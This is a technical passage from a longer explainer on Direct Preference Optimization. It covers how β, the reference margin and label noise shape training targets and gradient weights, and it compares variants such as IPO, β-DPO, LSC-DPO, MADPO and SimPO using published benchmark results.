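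Something else has to stop the margin from growing, and the tolerance τ in Kruzhilov's model is one candidate. The stopping formula is the target formula with p, the share of raters who agree with a label, set to 1 − τ/β. With τ = 0.0006, a run at β = 0.01 stops as if 6% of raters had disagreed with each label, and a run at β = 0.1 stops as if 0.6% had. This implied disagreement comes from the optimiser settings, not from the raters.

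Labels on similar pairs can also offset one another. In an extreme example from *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took grade-school mathematics questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved in every sampled attempt, and built preference pairs from its correct solutions. When they chose the preferred solution at random, DPO left test accuracy at 67.7%, against 67.8% before training. Random choice amounts to p = 0.5, for which the target is the reference margin. A ranking loss without a reference model, trained on the same questions with random scores, lowered accuracy to 64.6%. The nearly unchanged accuracy under DPO is what one would expect if the random labels had cancelled out, but it doesn't prove that the margins did not change.

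Azar and colleagues' own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

( Δθ − Δref − 1/(2β) )²

The loss on a single label now has a minimum, at a relative margin of 1/(2β). That is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. The implicit reward margin is β times the relative margin, so at the minimum it is always 1/2. DPO would reach the same value if 62% of labels preferred the same response.

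Rho describes this as one uniform target for every pair, which is true when each pair has a single label. If a share p of raters prefer the chosen response and the dataset includes all their labels, the average squared error is lowest at (2p − 1)/(2β), so the target for a 75% majority is half the maximum. IPO therefore responds to disagreement, but its target grows linearly with p and never exceeds 1/(2β).

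The cap gives the reference margin more influence. At β = 0.1, IPO adds at most 5 nats to the reference margin, so a pair with Δref = −15 has a target of −10 even when every rater agrees. In general, IPO's optimum ranks a pair wrongly whenever Δref is below −1/(2β), however strong the preference. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO to avoid overfitting on single labels will therefore probably need a smaller β if the dataset has many pessimistic pairs.

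β settings do not carry over between DPO and IPO, either. Kruzhilov notes that IPO's initial slope is 1/β, so reducing β makes its first steps larger. At β = 0.01, the initial slope is 100 for IPO and 0.005 for DPO, a ratio of 20,000.

IPO has done poorly in other researchers' comparisons. In *LSC-DPO*, it scored 8.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama3-8B, against 19.2 for DPO, and 14.9 with Qwen3-8B, against 17.2 for DPO. In Rho's tests on summaries, it was the weakest of the four methods. Both papers propose a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to tune IPO further, but these results offer little evidence that its finite target improves the answers.

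Label smoothing is a milder option. The loss treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability ε, and its minimum lies at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that is 22 nats, the same as for a 90% majority. The developer has to choose a single ε for all pairs.

### Changing β from batch to batch

β-DPO, by Wu and colleagues, adjusts β for each batch of training pairs. As Rho describes it, the rule is

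β_batch = β · ( 1 + m · (average relative margin − h₀) )

where m lies between 0 and 1 and h₀ is a threshold. The reasoning is that pairs with a large margin are easy and call for restraint, while pairs with a small margin need a stronger signal. With β = 0.1, m = 0.5 and h₀ = 10, a batch that averages 12 nats gets β = 0.2. A batch that averages 7 nats gets β = −0.05, and a negative β trains the policy towards the rejected responses. Rho points out this instability, and also that a batch with both easy and hard pairs gets a compromise that suits neither. β-DPO additionally filters each batch, favoring pairs with margins near the threshold.

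The rule in *LSC-DPO* goes in the opposite direction and lowers β as margins grow. After each step k it sets

β(k+1) = β(k) · exp( −η · (β(k) · m(k) − z*) )

where m(k) is the batch's average relative margin, η sets the speed of adjustment and z* is the implicit reward margin to maintain. The main experiments aim for a z* of about 0.4, which corresponds to a gradient weight of 0.40. If β is 0.01 and the average relative margin is 60 nats, their product is 0.6, which is too high, so β starts to fall. It would settle at 0.4/60 ≈ 0.0067. The adjustment is stable as long as η · z* is between 0 and 2. In tests with z* = 0.4, the gradient weight fluctuated heavily at η = 5, the edge of the stable range, and the rule failed to hold it at η = 8.

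Because β keeps falling as the margins rise, the average pair always has a substantial gradient weight. But the implicit reward loses much of its meaning, because an average margin fixed at 0.4 corresponds to 60% agreement among raters, however much they actually agree. The relative margin also has no final target, since it can grow indefinitely while β shrinks to match. The loss stays roughly constant, so it is a poor measure of progress.

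On AlpacaEval 2, this rule scored 22.7 with Llama3-8B and 22.1 with Qwen3-8B. A fixed β scored 19.2 and 17.2, and β-DPO scored 16.6 and 16.4. A decreasing β alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Linear, exponential and cosine schedules with the same first and last values of β as the adaptive run scored between 19.1 and 20.3 with Llama3-8B.

With this rule, the developer still has to choose an initial β. Starting at 0.8 instead of 0.01 lowered the score from 22.7 to 15.2, because the gradient weight fell quickly before the adjustment took effect. Targeting a higher gradient weight for the rest of training, to make up for the lost signal, raised the score to 19.7.

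### A separate β for each pair

Wu and colleagues' reasoning about easy and hard pairs applies more naturally to individual pairs than to batches. He and colleagues give each pair its own β before training starts. Three language models, each with three different prompts, rate the size of the quality difference between the two responses and the confidence that it is real. The method multiplies the two ratings, combines the products across prompts and models, and maps the result to a β between 0.03 and 0.3. For example, a clear factual error rated 0.8 for size and 0.9 for confidence gets β = 0.22, while a doubtful difference in style rated 0.2 and 0.5 gets β = 0.057.

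Here the clear cases get a large β because He and colleagues want them to have the most influence. AdamW does not undo this, since it cancels only a factor that all the gradients share. A pair with β = 0.3 therefore starts with ten times the influence of a pair with β = 0.03. This advantage lasts only until both have gained about 10 nats, after which the pair with the smaller β has more influence.

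At the exact optimum, the schedule works against its purpose. Suppose 99% of raters would choose the factually correct answer and 60% would choose the better style. With β = 0.1 for both pairs, these preferences add 46 nats to the reference margin for the factual pair and 4 for the style pair. With the separate values above, they add 20 and 7. The schedule gives the factual error more weight early in training but a smaller final margin, and does the reverse for the style difference. It makes most sense for short runs that end well before the optimum.

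He and colleagues tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2. The best version of the method for each model beat DPO on two models (7.55 against 7.45 for Qwen3-4B, and 42.15 against 41.08 for Gemma-3-4B) and lost on the other two. The default version, which combines all the ratings, scored slightly below DPO on each of the three models for which they report it, but above random values of β from the same range, so the ratings carry some information. The DPO baseline used the best β of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all well above the values that worked best for Liu and colleagues, and a wider search might have improved it.

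Rho assigns large and small β the other way round. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model to estimate the reward gap h on each pair and then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

σ(c · h) / σ(h)

where c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If the dataset contains both labels in the proportions that Bradley–Terry predicts, this has the same optimum as giving the pair its own coefficient β/c. Hard pairs thus get a small β and easy pairs a large one. As He and colleagues prove, however, multiplying the loss by a fixed weight is not equivalent to changing β during training, because the weight does not affect how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows.

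In practice, the method mostly discounts close labels that contradict the reward model's scores. With c = 4 and an estimated gap of 0.5, the weight is 1.4 if the gap favors the chosen response and 0.32 if it favors the rejected one. For a clear pair with a gap of 8 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.98, which is almost no change.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had a language model compare the results. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the benefit came from boosting the hard pairs, which alone gave the policy a net win rate of 80–83% over the untrained model. Restraining the easy pairs alone gave 48–52%, and DPO gave 42–45%. These large differences may come more from the reward model's corrections to doubtful labels than from a per-pair β. Comparing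 MADPO with ordinary DPO trained on labels filtered by the same reward model would help to settle this.

### Published settings

The best value of β depends on the data, the model being trained, the length of training and the reference model. A stronger reference, for example, worked better with larger values. The table lists sweeps in which each run used a single, fixed β and the SFT checkpoint as the reference.

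| Source | Model | Data | Training | β tried | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 3 epochs, batches of 32 | 0.005–0.1 | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tulu-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 3 epochs, batches of 32 | 0.005–0.1 | 0.02 |
| *LSC-DPO* | Llama3-8B | UltraFeedback | 1 epoch, batches of 128 | 0.01–0.8 | 0.01 |

The best β in all three was well below the common default of 0.1, but how much the default lowered the score varied greatly. Mistral-7B scored 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at its best β. Llama3-8B scored 8.7 at β = 0.1 and 19.2 at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.8 it scored 6.6, no better than its 6.8 before DPO. Since 0.01 was the lowest value tried on Llama3-8B, its best β may be lower still. Llama3-8B was also trained for far fewer updates, roughly 500 against 6,000, which may partly explain why the default lowered its score more. A developer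 who changes the number of epochs or the batch size should therefore tune β again.

Values of β are comparable only between losses that treat length in the same way. Some methods, including SimPO, divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. For 300-token responses, a total of 110 nats becomes 0.37 nats per token, so β = 0.01 on the total corresponds to β = 3 on the per-token average. A published value above 1 may therefore reflect different units rather than a much tighter constraint.

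Recipes also handle length at different stages. SimPO averages over tokens in its loss, and Park and colleagues add a length penalty to DPO. In contrast, He and colleagues tell their annotators not to count verbosity as a merit, which affects β but leaves the form of the loss unchanged. In *LSC-DPO*'s tests, the length penalty raised DPO's length-controlled score from 17.2 to 19.3 on Qwen3-8B but only from 19.2 to 19.5 on Llama3-8B. SimPO scored 16.8 on Qwen3-8B and 19.7 on Llama3-8B. Neither correction was a consistent substitute for a good β. Because a smaller β tends to lengthen answers, a developer should compare values of β on a length-controlled score.

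The β that scores best on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark behind most of the β comparisons above, may not be the best on harder prompts or with a different judge. *LSC-DPO* reports a new Arena-Hard evaluation of public Llama3-8B checkpoints from the SimPO study, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4, the DPO model 16.3 and the SimPO model 20.1, so preference training appeared to have made the model worse, although the same kinds of training had raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.

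## What a wrong reference margin does during training

Most runs stop long before the policy reaches its target on every pair. A wrong reference margin affects such a run mainly through the gradient weight, σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), which sets how strongly each pair still changes the policy.

### Premature satisfaction

The weight on a pessimistic pair shrinks while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1. The policy has gained 2 nats and needs 1 more to rank the pair correctly, but the weight has already fallen from 0.5 to σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. Without a reference model, the same logistic loss would still give the pair a weight of σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

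At β = 0.1, the same pair has a weight of σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45, only a tenth below its starting value. The effect depends on β times the relative margin, so the example overstates it for small gaps at common settings. Yuan and colleagues chose between β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 in their DPO experiments. They also describe the decay as exponential, because the weight cannot exceed e⁻ᶻ, where z is the implicit reward margin. That bound is close to the true weight at z = 2 (0.14 against 0.12) but well above it at z = 0.2 (0.82 against 0.45).

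Many real gaps are much larger than 3 nats. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.25 nats per token and the reference model favors the rejected one, Δref is −50. At β = 0.1, when the policy has raised the margin Δθ from −50 to −30, the weight is 0.12, the same as in the example, but Δθ must rise another 30 nats to reach zero, where the ranking flips. The table shows how far the weight has fallen by that point.

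| Reference margin | β | Gradient weight at the flip | Loss at the flip | Updates needed, compared with a constant weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.7 times |
| −3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.1 times |
| −15 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.7 times |
| −50 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| −50 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.1 times |

The last column assumes that each update moves the margin in proportion to the pair's own weight and that no other pair affects it. Under these assumptions, the fading weight hardly matters when the margin starts at −15, but it makes a flip from −50 very unlikely unless β is small.

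Yang and colleagues call the region between Δref and zero the undesirable solution space, and argue that policies can become trapped there as the gradient weakens. "Trapped" is too strong, because the gradient on the pair still pushes the margin up, and its weight falls smoothly as the margin passes zero. They also write that the gradient is small when Δref is very negative, but the weight usually starts at one half whatever the value of Δref. The later loss of weight does more harm on pessimistic pairs only because the policy has to raise their margins to correct their ranking.

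Yuan and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of the size of the problem. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B Base ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly. Their remedy, treating negative reference margins as zero, raised this to 60.4%. About 40% of the pairs were still ranked wrongly even though the loss no longer faded early on them, so premature satisfaction seems to explain only a small part of the wrong rankings in that run. The rest may come from short training, conflicts between pairs or doubtful labels.

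### The loss at which a ranking flips

Chen and colleagues express the same obstacle as a loss threshold, −log σ(−βΔref), which they prove in their Theorem 4.1. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair with Δref = −15 has to fall from 0.69 to 0.20 before the pair flips. With Δref = −50, it has to fall to 0.007.

Average losses in real runs are usually far above these values. In Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback, for example, the validation loss ended at about 0.52. A pair with that loss has an implicit reward margin of 0.38, which is 38 nats of movement at β = 0.01 but only 3.8 nats at β = 0.1. At that loss, a pair with Δref = −15 would therefore have flipped to the correct ranking at the smaller β but would still be wrong at the larger one. An average also doesn't show the spread between pairs, so a developer can't use it to determine how many rankings have flipped.

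Chen and colleagues counted how often training flipped the ranking of a pair. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. The run they present in detail trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs. In it they followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. The loss fell steadily on every group except the pairs that the reference model ranked correctly and the policy ranked wrongly. But at the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already right. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until far into overfitting, after the point where a developer would normally have stopped.

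Reference models rank about 54% of HH-RLHF test pairs wrongly. If the training sample was similar, correcting a tenth of those pairs would raise ranking accuracy by at most about 5 points, less any pairs that went from right to wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, as expected when Δref sums over tokens. The easy pairs also had less ambiguous labels, so some of the pairs that stayed wrong may have provided little useful training signal.

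They conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. But the flip rate isn't fixed, and in Liu and colleagues' sweep, training Mistral-7B at β = 0.005 corrected, on net, almost half of its wrong rankings. Both results are consistent with the theorem, in which the loss required to correct a ranking depends on β times Δref. Whether ranking accuracy matters for quality is a separate question.

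### Pairs with too large a positive margin

A reference margin can also be positive and too large. Suppose Δref is +50 only because the rejected response is 100 tokens longer than the chosen one. With β = 0.1 and a 75% majority for the chosen response, the target for the policy's margin is +61. At the start of training, the policy already makes the chosen response e⁵⁰ times as likely as the rejected one, but the pair gets the same weight as a pair that the policy ranks wrongly.

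The problem gets worse if other pairs lower this margin. Suppose they make long answers more likely, and the margin falls from +50 to +30. The model still favors the correct answer by an enormous factor, but the loss on the pair has risen to 2.1 and the weight to 0.88. Training now pushes on this pair more than seven times as hard as on the pessimistic pair that moved from −50 to −30, which the model still ranks incorrectly.

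A high loss therefore doesn't prove that the policy ranks a pair incorrectly. At β = 0.1, the policy ranks a pair with Δref = +15 correctly whenever the loss is below 1.7, and a pair with Δref = +50 correctly whenever it is below 5.0.

Yuan and colleagues keep positive reference margins in their loss, but acknowledge that the training loss and the policy's ranking remain mismatched on those pairs. Keeping a large margin is reasonable when it comes from an incoherent or off-topic rejected response, since the policy should preserve that gap. It is harder to defend when the margin comes from length, or when raters are nearly evenly split.

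An outside reference model can create the problem across a whole dataset. Kim and colleagues' SFT model has a mean margin of −39 nats, and their overfitted reference has a mean of +84. If the SFT model were trained against that reference at β = 0.1, a typical pair would start with a relative margin of about −123 nats and a weight above 0.9999. With nearly every weight close to 1, the loss would at first treat pairs almost equally. A smaller β would restore some of the differences.

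### When the reference is right and the label is wrong

Now suppose the reference model correctly favors one response by 15 nats, but a rater mistakenly marks the other as chosen. The pair is then pessimistic, with Δref = −15. Training pushes the policy towards the worse response, but at β = 0.1 the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the policy favors neither response. Without the reference model, the weight would start at 0.82 and still be 0.5 at that point. The drop in weight protects the policy from the labelling error here, though it delays a needed correction when the label is right.

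Δref alone does not show whether the label or the reference model is wrong. How often the fading helps depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, independently of the reference model's mistakes. If the reference ranks 90% of pairs correctly by the raters' true preferences, half of the recorded pessimistic pairs are label errors. If it ranks only 50% correctly, which is close to the accuracies on HH-RLHF, only 10% of those pairs are label errors, and the fading mostly slows corrections that the policy needs.

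*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a suspect label in a preference set built from UltraFeedback prompts. The prompt asks for only a single integer from 1 to 14 that classifies a text. The chosen response starts with the correct number, 13, and then continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, many of them wrong. *RE-PO* proposes a method for estimating how trustworthy each label is, which gave this one a confidence of about 0.04. The extra text probably also made the chosen response much less likely under the reference model, in which case a negative Δref would be correct.

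Random label errors shrink the preference term in the DPO target but leave the reference margin unchanged. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, so the preference adds 22 nats. If 10%, 20% or 30% of labels are swapped at random, the observed majority falls to 82%, 74% or 66%, and the preference adds about 15, 10 or 7 nats. With Δref = −15, the target falls from +7 without errors to −8 with 30% of labels swapped, which reverses the ranking. With Δref = +15, it falls from +37 to +22, so the ranking stays correct. Noisier labels therefore increase both the benefit of a good reference model and the harm from a bad one.

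#### An experiment with flipped labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) measured the damage from flipped preference labels on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They flipped a random share of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained the model on them for two epochs, with the starting checkpoint as the reference and β = 0.01. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy that DPO had trained on the original labels, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality.

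| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing at the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The reference margin may still give some protection, despite DPO's decline. At β = 0.01, a pair with Δref = −15 still has a weight of 0.46 when its ranking reverses, so the reference model did little to prevent the reversal. A larger β might have reduced the damage, but it would also have slowed learning from the correct labels.

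The two methods that held up both use the implicit reward margin to assess each label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) considers whether each label is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the losses for the three cases according to how strongly the margin supports each. Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight from 0 to 1. At 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at 1/2 it has no effect, and at 0 it trains as if the label were reversed. Only pairs whose margin clearly contradicts the label get a weight below 1.

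The implicit reward margin is zero on every pair at the start of training, so it can't help identify wrong labels until the policy has learned from other pairs. Both methods therefore begin with ordinary DPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes another approach, PerpCorrect, which uses the difference in perplexity between the two responses to find wrong labels. Perplexity is a function of the average log-likelihood per token, and on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm that average ranked responses barely better than chance for ordinary reference models. A model would probably need some preference training before its perplexities could help identify wrong labels in those datasets.

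Late in training, ordinary DPO may give the most gradient weight to mislabelled pairs. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up each pair's gradient weight over training. For GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total at first and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. They also report concentration within three epochs of full fine-tuning in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The pairs that receive the most weight are those whose relative margin grows most slowly. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, Δref has no direct influence on which pairs these are. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among them because correctly labelled pairs push the policy the other way.

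A single label is weak evidence of a mistake. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label has a 50% prior chance of being flipped, even someone who knew the true reward gap would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^gap). For a pair on which 75% of raters agree, that probability is 25%. Identifying every flipped label among n pairs requires reward gaps of order log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is about 10, a gap at which 99.995% of raters agree.

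Their experiment reflects this difficulty. The reliability weights flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the clean ones, and at most half of the flagged labels were flipped. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance would, yet the resulting policies did just as well. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the gain. Neither can softening every label equally, since label smoothing did worse than plain DPO. Errors in the original UltraFeedback labels, which may be common, would not explain why untargeted corrections helped as much as targeted ones.

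### A growing margin with falling likelihoods

The margin can grow even while both responses become less likely. When the chosen response becomes less likely, this is called likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured it on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF. DPO increased the margin by 14.45 nats, but the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of the rejected ones by 26.35. A typical chosen response therefore became about 150,000 times less likely. The log-likelihood of the model's own most probable outputs rose by 5.85 nats.

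Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, explain how this happens. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO update on one pair changes the two log-likelihoods in proportion to

chosen: ‖s⁺‖² − s⁺·s⁻

rejected: s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁻‖²

The product s⁺·s⁻ measures how much the gradients of the two responses overlap. It is usually positive because both responses answer the same prompt in similar language, so pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Their product is 1.2, so the chosen log-likelihood changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The margin grows by 0.85 although both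 responses lose probability. If the lengths are swapped, both responses gain probability. If they are equal, the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it.

The gradient weight and β scale the changes to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equally, so on a single pair a wrong reference margin alters the speed of the update but not its direction. It can still have an indirect effect by shifting weight between pairs. Unlikely tokens generally have larger gradients than likely ones, so pairs with a strongly positive Δref, whose rejected response is already improbable, may be the most prone to displacement. The same reasoning suggests that displacement should get worse as training makes the rejected response less likely.

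Several 2026 papers report that kind of late change. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained a vision-language model, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly under DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000. The chosen reward ended near +2 and the rejected reward near −25. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, but almost all of the 27-point margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that late in DPO training on reasoning tasks, the chosen reward stopped growing while the rejected reward fell drastically.

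The size of the margin gives little indication of which pattern has occurred. Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses on the same model and data:

| Method | Change in margin | Change in chosen log-likelihood | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after an extended SFT stage | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit reward to a fixed scale | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

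The second and third rows have nearly the same margin, but the chosen responses lost 12 nats in one and 1 nat in the other.

Both likelihoods can fall without anything being wrong. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to about 0.05 and that of B from 0.3 to 0.24, and raises that of C from 0.1 to 0.71. In a pair where a rater chose B over A, both responses become less likely because the policy moves probability to C, which is better than either. Whether the fall is a problem depends on which responses gain the lost probability. The loss on the pair doesn't show which ones do, and the policy may move towards text that no rater has seen.

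A model can lose abilities during DPO training even when the likelihood of the chosen responses stays steady. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a length-normalised version of DPO with an added SFT term that keeps this likelihood steady. In one setting, the chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at some tasks, and the paper does not establish why.

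It is also unclear how much displacement harms a model. Chen, Wu and colleagues rescaled the two gradients to prevent it, which raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because ordinary DPO's low average may partly reflect a problem with the evaluation. The ordinary DPO model scored at about chance on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, but its 37.6% on grade-school mathematics was almost the same as the rescaled model's 38.2%. A general collapse would normally have sharply lowered both scores.

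### What to log

The mean implicit reward margin and the loss can both look good in every case above. The following measurements distinguish the cases and are most useful when computed on a fixed set of held-out pairs, grouped by the sign and size of Δref.

- Log reward accuracy and ranking accuracy together, with the mean policy margin on pessimistic pairs. If reward accuracy climbs while ranking accuracy stays flat, the policy is improving on the reference model without reversing its rankings.
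- Log the gradient weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. A weight below about 0.2 points to premature satisfaction. A weight near 0.5 means that the policy has barely moved on those pairs, so the learning rate or the length of training is a likelier cause.
- Log the weight on pairs with a large positive Δref. If it rises well above 0.5 while the ranking stays correct, training is working to restore a margin that may only reflect length.
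- List the training pairs whose implicit reward margin is still negative late in the run. Some will have wrong labels and others will simply be hard, so someone should read a sample before removing any.
- Log the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods separately. If the chosen one is steady or rising and the rejected one is falling, the policy is separating the pair as intended. If both are falling, the policy is moving probability to other text.
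- Generate answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint, and track the log-likelihood of some unrelated good responses. If both likelihoods in the pairs are falling but the new answers are better, the policy has probably found better responses. If the answers become repetitive or the unrelated responses also lose many nats, the run has gone too far.

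## Correcting the margin

The remedies in this section mostly change one term of the loss. Where DPO subtracts Δref from the policy margin, they subtract some other quantity T:

loss on one pair = −log σ( β(Δθ − T) )

Finding the new target takes some care because raters disagree. A dissenting label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so a reference margin of −15 under the majority's label becomes +15 under a dissenter's. Some of the substitutes for Δref do not change sign in this way. Write T₁ for the value of T when a label agrees with the majority and T₂ for its value when a label disagrees, and let Δθ be the policy's margin for the majority's choice. The average loss is lowest where the two kinds of label balance:

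p · σ( −β(Δθ − T₁) ) = (1 − p) · σ( β(Δθ + T₂) )

If T₂ = −T₁, this gives the usual target, T₁ + log(p/(1−p))/β. Otherwise one has to solve the equation. The examples below use the same pair as before, with Δref = −15, β = 0.1 and a 75% majority. DPO's target for this pair is −4.

### Scaling the margin

Cho's objection was that a single β multiplies both the policy margin and the reference margin, so reference models that rank every pair alike can still lead to different policies. The direct remedy is to give the reference margin a coefficient of its own, γ:

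loss on one pair = −log σ( β(Δθ − γΔref) )

The scaled margin still changes sign with the label, so the target is γΔref + log(p/(1−p))/β. The table shows how γ affects the example pair and one with Δref = +15. The starting weights apply when the policy begins as a copy of the reference model.

| γ | Target when Δref = −15 | Loss at which that pair's ranking flips | Starting weight when Δref = −15 | Starting weight when Δref = +15 |
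|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | +3.5 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (DPO) | −4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −11.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | −19 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the reference margin by 0.5 exactly corrects a reference model whose margins are all twice too large, which changing β cannot do. Multipliers below 1 also give more weight, from the first training step, to pessimistic pairs, in which the reference model favors the rejected response.

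However, lowering γ shrinks the good margins along with the bad ones. At γ = 0.5, the target on a pair with Δref = +15 falls from +26 to +18.5, even if the reference model was right about that pair. At γ = 0, the reference model disappears from the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the objective then becomes the average reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The entropy term discourages the policy from collapsing onto one answer, but it does not favor fluent text over nonsense.

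Chen and colleagues extended their comparison of ranking accuracy and win rate to nine values of γ from 0 to 2, keeping the best Pythia 2.8B model for each. When the reference model had more influence, the two measures rose and fell together. Among models whose weights had moved far from their starting point, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. They used γ to study this relationship and do not recommend a value, but their results are a reason not to choose γ by ranking accuracy, which would favor weakening the reference model's influence too much.

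### Replacing it with a constant

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and make two other changes. They divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the response, and they subtract a constant target margin t, which they write as γ:

loss on one pair = −log σ( (β/n⁺) · log πθ(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) · log πθ(y⁻ | x) − t )

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and t between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and t = 1, the gradient weight is one half when the chosen response's average log-likelihood is 0.5 nats per token above the rejected one's.

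The constant always favors the labelled response, so T₁ and T₂ have the same sign. At β = 2 and t = 1, the balance equation for a 75% majority gives a target of 0.89 nats per token, compared with 0.55 when t = 0. For two 200-token responses, the margins are 178 and 110 nats. If raters are evenly split, the target is zero for any t, because the constants on opposing labels cancel. DPO's target on such a pair would be Δref, including its error.

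*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, in which t is the reference margin. But a uniform model gives every token the same probability, so its length-normalised margin is zero on every pair. No reference model could produce a constant positive margin, because a margin of t for A over B and t for B over C implies a margin of 2t for A over C. The target margin is better understood as a threshold for the policy's margin in favour of whichever response is labelled as preferred.

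Length normalisation corrects for differences in response length. In the earlier pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one, both averaging −0.5 nats per token, Δref was −50 because of length alone. SimPO starts that pair at a margin of zero. If the loss used summed log-probabilities without a reference model, the policy would have to raise the longer response's total above the shorter one's. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probabilities of long text and can make the model degenerate.

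SimPO drops the term that ties the policy to the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two stayed reasonably small anyway. They credit a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they know. SimPO also starts from the SFT checkpoint, so the policy is still close to that model early in training. But they acknowledge that, in principle, a policy could reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. The target margin also needs tuning. As they raised it, reward accuracy kept improving, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell.

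### The dispute over removing the reference

SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings. The scores, adjusted for length, were:

| Model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 |

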